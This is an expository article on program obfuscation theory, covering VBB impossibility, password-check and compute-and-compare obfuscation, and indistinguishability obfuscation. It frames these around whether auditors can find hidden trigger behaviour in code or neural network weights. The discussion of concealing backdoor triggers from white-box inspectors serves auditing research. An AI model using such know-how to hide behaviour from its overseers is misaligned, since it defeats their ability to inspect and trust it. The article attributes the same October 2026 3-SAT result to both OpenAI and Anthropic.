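# Program obfuscation and the limits of inspecting code and neural network weights for hidden functions

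## What it means to inspect a program for hidden functions

Program obfuscation is the rewriting of a computer program so that it does the same job as before while a reader learns as little as possible from its text. Programmers do it to protect commercial software from copying, and some do it for sport. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the winner of a 1998 contest for unreadable code, a Morse code translator written as a block of punctuation. The paper, which first appeared in 2001, opened the theoretical study of obfuscation. The theory matters to cryptographers, software vendors and anyone who has to vouch for a program that somebody else wrote. An inspector of such a program worries about hidden functions. A hidden function is behaviour that appears only on rare inputs and that the program's maker has not disclosed. Its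 trigger is the input that activates it, or the property that activating inputs share.

### Text, function and access

A program's text specifies a function, a rule that assigns an output to each possible input. Many texts can specify the same function. For example, "add x to itself" and "multiply x by two" give the same result for every number. An obfuscator changes a program's text without changing its function. Any hidden behaviour is part of that function, so obfuscation can change how hard the behaviour is to find but cannot remove it.

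How hard a hidden function is to find also depends on the inspector's level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is access to the full system, which for a neural network includes its internal numbers and the ability to run any analysis on them. Grey-box access covers the levels in between. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) groups investigators in a similar way. Typically, the company that owns a model has white-box access, a business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, and an outside regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access.

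*AI Forensics* counts training data and development records as part of white-box access, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* puts such material in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The narrower meaning of white-box access is the useful one for asking what code or weights can hide. Under that meaning, the inspector has the complete code or network and must judge it without knowing how it was made.

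### One bad input among 18 quintillion

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and behaves properly on every value except one, which its maker picked at random. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 quintillion. An inspector with black-box access who tests a billion inputs per second would need about 585 years to try them all. The chance of finding the trigger is about one in 585 after a year of testing and one in 210,000 after a day.

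Choosing inputs cleverly does not help. Until the inspector hits the trigger, each test rules out one candidate and reveals nothing about the others, so q different tests find a random n-bit trigger with probability q/2ⁿ. *CS 594*, a set of lecture slides on cryptography (Block, 2026), derives a similar bound for a program with two kinds of secret trigger, where the probability after q queries is at most 2q/2ⁿ. Each additional bit doubles the number of tests needed for the same chance of success. For practical purposes, then, an inspector who can only run the program cannot tell it from one with no bad input. Barak and colleagues make the same observation about circuits.

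Now give the inspector the source code:

```
respond(x):
    if x == 7310582946120385517:
        misbehave
    otherwise:
        give the normal answer for x
```

Someone who reads the code sees the comparison at once, and the trigger with it. A trigger of 128 or 1,000 bits would make testing even less feasible but would be no harder to find by reading. But the maker could have written the same function in infinitely many other ways, most of which have no line that looks like a comparison. Obfuscation theory makes precise the question of whether a maker can write a program so that reading it gives no advantage over testing it.

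### What a neural network's weights are

A neural network lacks the plain comparison from the start. It consists of an architecture, which is a fairly short description of the arithmetic to perform, and a very long list of numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go on to the next layer. The weights are set by training, which usually starts from random values, runs the network on examples and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The training software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. An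 inspector with white-box access can read every weight and follow the computation for any chosen input. But if the network reacts to a trigger, the reaction may come from sums over thousands of weights, none of which has a programmer's name or comment to explain it.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about the functions that programs compute. More precisely, let L be a set of program texts such that any two programs that compute the same function are either both in L or both outside it. If some algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether it belongs to L, then L contains either all programs or none.

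The reason is the halting problem. A checker that could always determine whether a program ever misbehaves could also determine whether any program Q stops. It would check a new program that first runs Q, with Q's output switched off, and then misbehaves. This new program misbehaves exactly when Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether arbitrary programs stop, so no such checker can exist.

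Rice's theorem limits a reviewer less than it appears to. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but a reviewer has to judge only the programs submitted. The theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, some of which never stop. A real device is finite, and so is the list of inputs in the 64-bit example. Testing them all would take an impractical 585 years, but it would end. A reviewer can also decline to decide. One who passes only programs with a proof of harmlessness, and sends everything else back, will never pass a harmful program, but the makers of harmless programs that are hard to analyse will have to rewrite them.

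A finite version of Rice's theorem, with "no efficient algorithm" in place of "no algorithm", would be a greater threat to inspection. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³.) Barak and colleagues looked for such a version. The obvious translation fails, as Borchert and Stephan had noticed, because some questions purely about a program's function are easy to answer. For example, a single run shows whether a program outputs 0 when its input is all zeros. But that run requires only black-box access, which suggested a subtler conjecture: whatever an efficient algorithm can decide about a program's function from its text, an efficient algorithm can also decide from black-box access. If this were true, reading the program would give an inspector no decisive advantage on any question about its function that an efficient reader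 could answer for every program.

Barak and colleagues could not settle the conjecture, but they refuted a broader version in which the algorithm has to be right only about programs from two specified groups. Their refutation assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, a reader can quickly answer some questions about a program's behaviour that a tester cannot. It is a separate question whether detecting a trigger can be made hard for the reader too, and that question leads to P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

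### Searching a circuit for its trigger

The standard finite model of a program is the Boolean circuit, in which wires carry 0s and 1s from the inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates to the outputs. Engineers can turn any program with bounded inputs and running time into a circuit, and that includes a neural network on a real computer.

Suppose an inspector has a suspect circuit and a trusted one that should do the same job. Chip designers make this kind of comparison daily to confirm that an optimised design still matches the original. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The designer feeds both circuits the same inputs, connects each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and combines the results into one output. The combined circuit is called a miter. If some input makes the miter output 1, the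 two designs disagree on that input, and for an inspector it is a trigger. If no input does, the designs are equivalent. Comparing the circuits is therefore a single satisfiability (SAT) problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s for a formula's variables makes the formula true.

Checking a proposed trigger is easy, since the inspector runs both circuits once and compares. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions with this feature: whenever the answer is yes, some short piece of evidence exists that an efficient algorithm can check. P is the class of questions that an efficient algorithm can answer outright, with no evidence supplied. Whether P equals NP amounts to asking whether quick checking always brings quick finding with it. SAT is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. If P equals NP, an inspector can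 find the trigger in any circuit, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time, and no rewriting of the text at reasonable length can prevent it. (The polynomial might still be too large to be of any use.)

To clear a program, an inspector must show the opposite, that the two circuits agree on every input. One input on which they differ refutes this, but nobody knows of short evidence that confirms it in all cases. The class coNP consists of questions whose "no" answers have short evidence. Deciding whether two circuits agree everywhere is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as any question in that class, and an efficient algorithm for it exists only if P equals NP.

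Deciding whether one particular input bit ever affects a circuit's output is a much more modest question, but it is just as hard. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) includes a short proof that this problem is coNP-complete. The proof takes any formula χ in variables z₁ to zₖ and builds the circuit "x AND χ(z)". The bit x affects the output only when z satisfies χ, so it never has an effect exactly when χ is unsatisfiable. Anyone who could always recognise an input bit that has no effect could therefore also recognise every unsatisfiable formula. In the 64-bit example, seeing the comparison was enough, but a reader of this circuit can see x immediately and may still be unable to find out whether it ever affects the output.

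Completeness results describe the worst case, however, and equivalence problems are much easier in everyday practice. The University of Washington's *CSE 311 Lecture 03* notes that a full truth table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, yet automatic provers settle equivalence problems with millions of variables. Zhu and colleagues cut solving times by up to 92 per cent on a collection of industrial and public circuits by setting up the miter more carefully. Solvers work well when the two circuits share much of their internal structure. Ordinary optimisation software removes some of that shared structure, even when nobody intends to hide anything, which makes the comparison harder.

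Proving that two circuits compute the same function can be hard even when the circuits are small. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern SAT solvers cannot prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers agree on their middle output bit. A specialised method does it in four minutes, but its memory use doubles with every extra input bit. A 16-bit multiplier has only 32 bits of input, so a tester running a billion cases a second could try them all in a little over four seconds. When a circuit has few inputs, testing all of them can be faster than reasoning about its text. Chip designers also have a trusted original to compare with, while someone inspecting a trained network usually has neither that nor an exact definition of misbehaviour.

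In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT (a restricted form of SAT that is still NP-complete) needs time of at least 2 to the power cn for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm lowers the exponent to the order of n·log log n/√(log n). Its running time is still far more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for several other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Searching a large circuit for a trigger has the same difficulty, because the standard translation assigns a variable to every gate, and a circuit with 64 inputs may have a million gates. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step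 Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow also predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method in existing SAT solvers.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two informal reasons: many people have looked for an efficient SAT algorithm and failed, and such an algorithm would also solve everything else in NP. Neither is a proof, and long failure to find a faster algorithm had also been a reason to believe the exponential time hypothesis. Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that every efficient inspector fails on some circuits. Someone who wants to hide a function must also be able to produce such circuits on demand, with the behaviour and trigger they choose.

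### Five views

There are five views on what an inspector can learn from a program's full code or a neural network's full weights. The first is that perfect ("virtual black-box") obfuscation is impossible in general, because every working version of certain programs exposes a secret that someone who could only run the program would not learn. The second is that code can still hide a function through indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker guarantee under which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two equally long programs with identical behaviour. The third is that trained weights can also hide a function from a reader who sees all of them. The fourth, held by more optimistic researchers, is that inspection works on the networks people actually train, even if it fails on specially constructed ones. The fifth, which the US Air Force applies to the software in nuclear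 weapons, is that only artefacts written to be reviewed deserve trust.

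## The view that code always gives something away: why perfect obfuscation is impossible

No obfuscator can hide what a program does when it runs. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives two extreme cases. If a program outputs its author's credit card number on input 0, so does every equivalent program, and anyone who tries that input gets the number. If the number appears only in a comment, a good obfuscator should leave no trace of it, because comments don't affect the output. Someone reading perfectly obfuscated code could learn only what they could learn by running it.

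Such an obfuscator would be very useful. Barak imagines a program that contains the key to all his encrypted email but decrypts only messages about one urgent project. He could give a colleague an obfuscated copy before going on holiday, without worrying that the colleague would extract the key and read his other email. The idea is also old. According to Barak and colleagues, Diffie and Hellman suggested in their original paper on public-key cryptography that a "one-way compiler" might turn readable programs into machine code that nobody could reverse.

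### The definition of virtual black-box obfuscation

Barak and colleagues call the perfect version virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. A VBB obfuscator O turns any circuit C into a circuit O(C) and meets three conditions:

- **Functionality.** O(C) computes the same function as C.
- **Polynomial slowdown.** The size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is a fixed polynomial.
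- **Virtual black-box property.** For every efficient algorithm A there is an efficient algorithm S such that, for every circuit C, |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[Sᶜ(|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|), where α is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial.

A stands for the reader. It receives the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, which can be the answer to any yes-or-no question about the program. S, which cryptographers call a simulator, is given the size of C and can run C on inputs of its choice, but it never sees any code. The superscript in Sᶜ denotes this black-box access. If S can always match A's answers this closely, then seeing the obfuscated code gives A no advantage.

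The size limit excludes a trivial solution. Without it, an obfuscator could print a table of the program's output for every input, which would reveal nothing about how the original worked. For a program with 64-bit inputs, the table would have 18 quintillion rows.

The restriction to one-bit answers makes the definition easier to satisfy. If A could output anything, it could output O(C), a short working program for the function. A simulator usually cannot write such a program after a limited number of test runs, so the stronger definition would be trivially impossible to meet. Barak and colleagues wanted to show that even the weakest reasonable definition is impossible to meet, because that rules out every stronger one too.

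### A program that takes another program as input

The whole proof depends on the fact that someone who has a program's text can feed that text to another program, while someone who can only run the program cannot.

Choose two secret strings a and b at random, each k bits long, and write two programs:

```
C(x):
    if x == a: output b
    otherwise: output k zeros

D(P):
    run program P on input a
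    if the result is b: output 1
    otherwise: output 0
```

A reader who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get 1. This still works after both are obfuscated. The obfuscated D does the same job as D, so it runs the obfuscated C on a, obtains b and outputs 1. The reader doesn't need to know a or b, or understand either program.

If the reader instead runs D on Z, a program that outputs zeros on every input, the result is 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. One run is therefore enough to tell C from Z.

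A simulator has to tell C from Z by queries alone. It can try inputs on the first program, and each try has a 1/2ᵏ chance of hitting a. It can also submit programs of its own to D, but b is random, so each one has only a 1/2ᵏ chance of turning a into b. It cannot submit C itself because it does not have C's code. After q queries, the probability that it has seen anything other than zeros is at most q/2ᵏ, and until it does, it cannot distinguish C from Z.

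With k = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of a. A tester making a billion queries per second for a year has roughly one chance in 10²² of getting an answer other than zeros.

VBB obfuscation would require a simulator that, like the reader, almost always outputs 1 when the first program is C and almost never does when it is Z. No efficient simulator can behave that differently in the two cases, so no obfuscator can protect this pair of programs.

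D as written might never finish, because the program it receives might run forever. Barak and colleagues therefore make D stop and output 0 if that program hasn't finished after a fixed polynomial number of steps. Their definition of obfuscation for programs of this kind also limits how much slower an obfuscated program may be than the original, so the obfuscated C always finishes before D reaches its step limit.

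### Joining the two programs

The argument so far uses two programs, but the definition applies to one program at a time. Barak and colleagues therefore combine the two into a single program F, with an extra input bit that selects which one to run: F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

A reader who receives an obfuscated F makes two copies, fixing the switch at 0 in the first to get a working version of C and at 1 in the second to get a working version of D. Running the second copy on the first produces the same result as before. In the comparison case, F contains Z instead of C. Black-box access to F gives the reader no more than black-box access to C and D separately, so the bound of q/2ᵏ still holds. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length, without any unproved assumption.

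### Why circuits need an extra step

The argument is harder to make for circuits, the finite model that fits real devices. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, too few to take in its own description. The two copies of F are equally large, so neither can take the other's description as input. Adding input wires to D does not help, because that also makes F larger and its description longer.

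Barak and colleagues solve this with a version of D that can test a circuit piece by piece. The new D contains an encryption key and can do three things:

- It outputs an encryption of any requested bit of a.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, such as AND, and outputs an encryption of the result.
- It takes k encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to b, outputs a.

A reader who has the text of C first asks for the encrypted bits of a. The reader then works through C gate by gate, using D to get each gate's encrypted output without learning the values. This ends with an encryption of C's output on a, which is b. The reader submits this encryption to D, which returns a. The reader then runs the first circuit on the string D returned and sees whether the output is b or zeros. If C has a million gates and k is 128, the procedure takes 1,000,129 requests. Each request is short,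 so C can be far larger than D's input.

A black-box user can also ask for the encrypted bits of a, but has no list of gates to work through. The encryption must therefore resist someone who can combine encrypted bits at will. Such encryption exists if one-way functions do, so the result for circuits assumes that they exist.

Barak and colleagues then remove the assumption that one-way functions exist, for obfuscators that run efficiently. Suppose an efficient VBB obfuscator is applied to a small circuit that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and 0 on all others. Computing the obfuscated circuit from the secrets is easy, but recovering the secret bit from the obfuscated circuit is hard, because the VBB property means a reader can do no better than a tester, who will almost never find the secret input. An efficient VBB obfuscator would therefore yield one-way functions, whose existence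 has already been shown to rule out such an obfuscator. This contradiction means that no efficient VBB obfuscator for circuits exists, whether or not one-way functions do.

### How much the theorem rules out

Barak and colleagues also rule out most of the obvious ways around the impossibility result, such as letting the obfuscator run longer or hide less. Assuming one-way functions exist, they extend the construction to a family of circuits whose original source code a reader can recover from any equivalent program, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. With only black-box access, no efficient algorithm can recover the source or even predict one particular bit of it noticeably better than by guessing. An obfuscator therefore fails on these circuits even if it has unlimited computing time or tries to hide only that one bit.

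The theorem still holds if the obfuscator may change the program's behaviour, as long as the new program gives the right answer on each input with high probability. If factoring large integers is hard, even some simple circuits cannot be obfuscated. These circuits have constant depth and are built from threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

The same technique produces encryption and digital signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions. But anyone who obtains a program that encrypts or signs with a given key in one of these schemes can extract the key from it, even if the program is obfuscated.

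These results show that some programs have no VBB obfuscation, so a universal obfuscator, one that works on every program, cannot exist. But not every program has to give something away, and some functions are trivial to obfuscate. If a tester can work out the complete function from a few queries, an obfuscator can do the same and write a new program from the answers. That program contains nothing that a black-box user could not have found. Barak and colleagues concluded that cryptographers should look for weaker definitions, and in the same paper they proposed one, indistinguishability obfuscation.

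### Readers who know something else

A reader of real code usually has other information too, such as an earlier version, a manual or another program by the same maker. *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) adds such information to the definition of obfuscation. The reader receives the obfuscated program and some extra data z, while the simulator receives z and black-box access to the program and must still do as well as the reader. The paper distinguishes dependent auxiliary input, where z may be related to the specific program, from independent auxiliary input, where z is fixed before the program is chosen at random from its family.

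Their examples show that both situations arise easily. Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. Both contain the same secret key, so someone studying either program has the other as dependent auxiliary input. If Bob instead works for Alice and Carol, and each gives him a program that signs certain documents with her own key, the two programs are independent.

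For independent information, Goldwasser and Kalai prove an impossibility result about filter functions, which compute an output for x only if the user also supplies valid evidence about x. For example, a certification service might sign a user's public identity only once the user proves ownership of it by supplying a secret number. Suppose the evidence belongs to an NP-complete problem and the program behind the filter computes secure encryptions, certain digital signatures or pseudorandom functions (functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key). Then no obfuscator protects the filter from a reader who also has a second, independently chosen obfuscated program of a similar kind. These filters are much more natural programs than C and D.

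For dependent information, Goldwasser and Kalai prove that at least one of two impossibility results holds, but they do not determine which. The first concerns programs that hold a secret bit and release it only to someone who supplies valid evidence for a public statement. Either no obfuscator can protect such programs, for any NP-complete type of evidence, or no obfuscator can protect any family of pseudorandom functions, secure encryption algorithms or randomised signature algorithms.

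The argument is similar to the one about C and D. Let the extra data z be an obfuscated program that outputs a hidden bit when given a small circuit that agrees with the target program on a certain list of inputs. Anyone with the target's obfuscated code can submit that code as the circuit and get the bit. A black-box user can look up the target's outputs on the list, but they are too unpredictable to compress into a small circuit. So if z hides the bit from the black-box user, the target's obfuscation fails. Neither result depends on an unproved hardness assumption.

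A manual or earlier version won't necessarily have this effect, because the extra data in these proofs is itself an obfuscated program that responds to exactly the kind of evidence the target's code provides.

### Why inspectors cannot count on a leak

The theorem rules out perfect obfuscation, but it does not follow that a sufficiently careful inspector will find whatever a maker has hidden.

Barak and colleagues describe their construction as a "somewhat contrived counterexample". D, which comes with C, exposes C by recognising it. A maker who wants to conceal a trigger has no reason to include anything like D. Goldwasser and Kalai consider less artificial programs, but these are cryptographic programs containing a secret key, and the reader also needs suitable extra information.

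Even when a program leaks information, that information may not interest the inspector. VBB obfuscation fails if a reader can answer even one yes-or-no question that a tester cannot, but an inspector specifically wants to know whether any input activates undisclosed behaviour. Suppose one part of a program contains C and D, and an unrelated part contains a hidden function. The program cannot be VBB-obfuscated, because every version of it exposes the strings a and b. An inspector who extracts both strings has defeated the obfuscator under the formal definition but has learned nothing about the hidden function.

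The theorem also doesn't rule out obfuscating many ordinary programs perfectly, or nearly so. Cryptographers have shown how to do this, under strong assumptions, for one very simple type of program that matters to anyone looking for triggers.

### Password checks

A point function outputs 1 on a single input x and 0 on every other. A password check is a point function, and so is the test in the 64-bit example, which checks whether the input equals one particular number. Computer systems have long stored a scrambled value instead of the readable password. When a user types a password, the system scrambles it the same way and compares the two values. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) examines whether such a check can count as a black box in the formal sense.

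Previous work had shown that a program that checks a password x can be obfuscated if the scrambling function is completely random, but no short program can compute such a function. Ran Canetti's 1997 construction relied instead on an unusually strong number-theoretic assumption. Wee looked for a more general basis. The standard cryptographic tools are not enough. A one-way function can be hard to reverse and still reveal the first bit of x. A pseudorandom generator conceals its starting value only if that value is random, and people do not choose passwords at random. A commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, hides x so well that the program could no longer check a guess.

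Wee's construction uses a permutation π, a rule that gives each n-bit string a distinct n-bit output. Starting from the password x, the obfuscator applies π repeatedly to get 3n strings: x, π(x), π(π(x)) and so on. For each of these, it draws a random n-bit string, counts the positions where the two strings both have a 1, and stores whether the count is odd or even. The obfuscated program contains the random strings and the 3n stored bits. When a user enters y, the program repeats the calculation with y in place of x and accepts if all the bits agree. Any particular wrong password passes with probability 1/2³ⁿ.

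The security proof implies that, for any given efficient reader and all but relatively few passwords, the stored bits look almost the same as random bits. (The simulator handles the exceptional passwords by trying each one, since the list is short.) But if the 3n bits really were drawn at random, almost certainly no password would match them. At most 2ⁿ of the 2³ⁿ possible values are valid, so the chance of a match is at most 1/2²ⁿ. An inspector who finds such a check in a program can recognise it and identify the random strings and stored bits it uses. But unless the inspector guesses the password, there is no efficient way to find out whether any input passes the check. Wee describes the attacker's position as not much better than running a dictionary attack, which means trying likely passwords.

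These guarantees have limits. Wee uses a slightly weaker form of the VBB property, which allows a more accurate simulator to be larger, though Barak and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to this form too. The simulator may also need built-in advice about the reader that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that an obfuscated point function stays secure when the reader has independent auxiliary information, but they also give an example of related information that would let a reader calculate the password when combined with Wee's obfuscated check.

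The assumption about π is stronger than usual. Cryptographers normally require only that an efficient attacker reverse a function on no more than a negligible fraction of inputs, which can still be an enormous number. Wee requires that a polynomial-size attacker succeed on at most a polynomial number of inputs, so that no attack does much better than trial and error. Wee shows that something similar is necessary, but does not argue that the assumption is reasonable.

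Wee proves that no obfuscator for point functions can exist if circuit satisfiability can be solved substantially faster than by trying all inputs. Specifically, the algorithm would have to decide whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ multiplied by a polynomial in the circuit's size, where 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose a reader knows that all but the first few bits of the password are zero, but there are slightly too many unknown bits for a tester to try every combination in polynomial time. The reader could use the fast algorithm to check whether the obfuscated circuit accepts any input that begins with 1, which would reveal the first bit of the password.

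In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis by giving an algorithm with the running time in its title. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, which also counts a formula's solutions. But 3-SAT is a special case of circuit satisfiability, and Wee's condition is stated in terms of the number of inputs to a circuit. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, so the algorithm does not meet the condition, and it may still be possible to obfuscate password checks.

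### Checks on the result of a computation

A trigger can be more complicated than one fixed string. It might be any document whose contents, after some processing, yield a particular value. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) covers this much larger class. A compute-and-compare program applies an efficient function f to its input and outputs 1 if the result equals a target value y. In an extended version, the program outputs a secret message when the values match.

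They prove that their obfuscator hides f, y and the message, provided that y is sufficiently unpredictable to someone who knows the other two. The proof assumes that the learning-with-errors (LWE) problem is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would solve it. The hardness of LWE is a standard assumption in cryptography, so the proof has a firmer basis than Wee's.

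Wichs and Zirdelis prove a version of VBB obfuscation for programs drawn at random from a suitable distribution. This version is still strong enough that no efficient reader can find an input on which the program outputs anything but 0, so an inspector with the full obfuscated code is no more likely to find the trigger than one who can only run the program. As with passwords, the guarantee covers only the obfuscated piece and does not hide that the piece is there. It also cannot extend to every program that outputs 0 on almost all inputs. Wichs and Zirdelis cite earlier work showing that some of these programs cannot be obfuscated this way when the reader may have auxiliary information.

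Wichs and Zirdelis acknowledge that it may seem strange to build a program that works correctly on every input if its users can never find one that makes it output 1. They explain that some users may know more about y than others and can find such an input, as the person who chose y can.

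## The view that code can hide a function from its reader: indistinguishability obfuscation

Password checks and compute-and-compare programs are special cases. Hiding a function in an arbitrary program requires an obfuscator that accepts any program, and Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator can meet the virtual black-box standard. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker standard from the same paper, compares two programs with each other rather than one program with a black box. For twelve years nobody knew how to achieve it for general programs. Cryptographers now have a construction that rests on well-studied assumptions. This construction is the main support for the view that an inspector can read all of a program's code and still miss a hidden function.

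### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient, randomised algorithm iO that takes a circuit C and a security parameter λ, a number that the user can raise to make the result harder to attack. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, set two conditions:

- **Completeness.** For every circuit C and every input x, the obfuscated circuit outputs C(x) with probability 1.
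- **Indistinguishability.** Let C₀ and C₁ have the same size and satisfy C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x. Then for every efficient algorithm D, |Pr[D(iO(λ, C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(λ, C₁)) = 1]| is negligible in λ.

D is the reader, who may know both original circuits and has to work out which of them the obfuscator started from. Take two short programs whose input x is a positive whole number:

```
P(x):
    if x*x + x is odd: output "the safe code is 4471"
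    otherwise: output 0

Q(x):
    output 0
```

Since x*x + x is the product of x and x + 1, one of which is always even, the test in P always fails. P and Q therefore compute the same function. If the programmer pads Q to the length of P with instructions that do nothing, no efficient reader can tell the obfuscated P from the obfuscated Q. Q doesn't contain the safe code, so a reader of the obfuscated P can do no better than guess the code.

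If the test in P were "if x*x + x == 56", P would output its message on input 7 and Q would output 0. The definition guarantees nothing about two programs whose outputs differ on even one input. An obfuscator could attach a note to every program stating that program's output on input 7 and still satisfy the definition, because equivalent programs would get identical notes.

In the original P, anyone who knows some school algebra can see that the message is unreachable. iO protects an unreachable message just as well when nobody can see that it is unreachable. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that releases a secret bit to anyone who supplies values that satisfy a given formula. If no values satisfy the formula, the program behaves the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, and iO hides which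 bit it contains. Cryptographers call this scheme witness encryption.

A more obvious way to hide a programmer's choices would be to rewrite every program in a canonical form, a standard text that depends only on the function. Jain, Lin and Sahai give the example of the polynomial (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶. It expands to eight terms, from 32x¹⁵y to 32xy¹⁵, and any other formula for it expands to the same eight. With many variables, however, the expansion can be exponentially longer than the original formula. A truth table is a canonical form for circuits, but for a circuit with n input bits it has 2ⁿ rows. iO instead produces what Jain and colleagues call a pseudocanonical form. Two equivalent programs still give different texts, but no efficient algorithm can tell which program a text came from.

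If P equals NP, efficient iO exists. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that the obfuscator could find the smallest circuit equivalent to the one it received and output that. However, an inspector could still find triggers in this case.

### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

The definition of iO doesn't specify what an obfuscated program keeps secret. Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a guarantee that is easier to interpret. They call an obfuscator O best possible if everything an efficient reader can learn from O(C₁) can also be learned from any other circuit C₂ of the same size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that the outputs L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable. This simulator is given the full description of C₂, whereas the simulator in the virtual black-box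 definition can only run the program.

Every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator meets this standard. Given C₂, the simulator computes O(C₂) and runs L on the result. Because C₁ and C₂ are equivalent and equally large, no efficient algorithm can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂). L is efficient, so its outputs on them must also be indistinguishable. The obfuscator has to be efficient because the simulator runs it.

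C₂ can be any equivalent circuit, including one disguised with a better, unpublished method. If the text of C₂ hides a secret, so does O(C₁), provided that the programmer first pads C₁ to the length of C₂. iO therefore hides whatever any obfuscation of that size could hide.

The best possible obfuscation of a program can still fail to hide its secrets. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm can compute it from any diagram of polynomial size. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram achieves iO perfectly, even against a reader with unlimited computing power. But when the program is a password check, the reader can follow the one path that leads to 1 and read off the password. No diagram of this kind can hide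 a password, so even the best possible one reveals it. General circuits can hide a password if Wee's assumption about one-way permutations is correct.

For general circuits, the guarantee applies only to efficient readers. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that if an efficient obfuscator achieved iO against readers with unlimited computing power, even for only a simple type of logical formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly broad complexity classes built from P and NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it does not collapse.

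### The 2013 candidate and the attacks on it

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator for all circuits in 2013. Oded Goldreich, who co-wrote the original definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), said in his comments on their paper that he had been very sceptical that iO would have applications. He had seen it mainly as a notion that the impossibility theorem did not rule out.

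The candidate obfuscator starts with shallow circuits, in which the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the input size. It uses a theorem of David Barrington's to turn such a circuit into a list of pairs of matrices. For each pair, the user picks one matrix if a particular input bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The product of the chosen matrices is the identity matrix exactly when the circuit outputs 0. To disguise the matrices, the obfuscator multiplies them by random factors that cancel out in the full product. It then encodes their entries with a multilinear map, which lets the user combine the hidden numbers in prescribed ways and learn only whether the final result is zero.

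Deeper circuits need another step. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit under two separate keys of a fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data. The user runs the encrypted circuit, and only the final decryption, which a shallow circuit can perform, needs the matrix method.

The security of the matrix method depended on a new hardness assumption. Garg and colleagues proved that the assumption holds against attackers who use the encoded matrices only in the prescribed ways, but real attackers could try others. Over the next few years, cryptographers repeatedly broke multilinear maps and the obfuscators built on them, and others repaired the schemes or proposed new ones. According to Jain and colleagues, these cycles of attacks and fixes further reduced confidence in the approach. Methods designed without security proofs did no better. In a 2021 contest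 for practical obfuscation methods, attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended.

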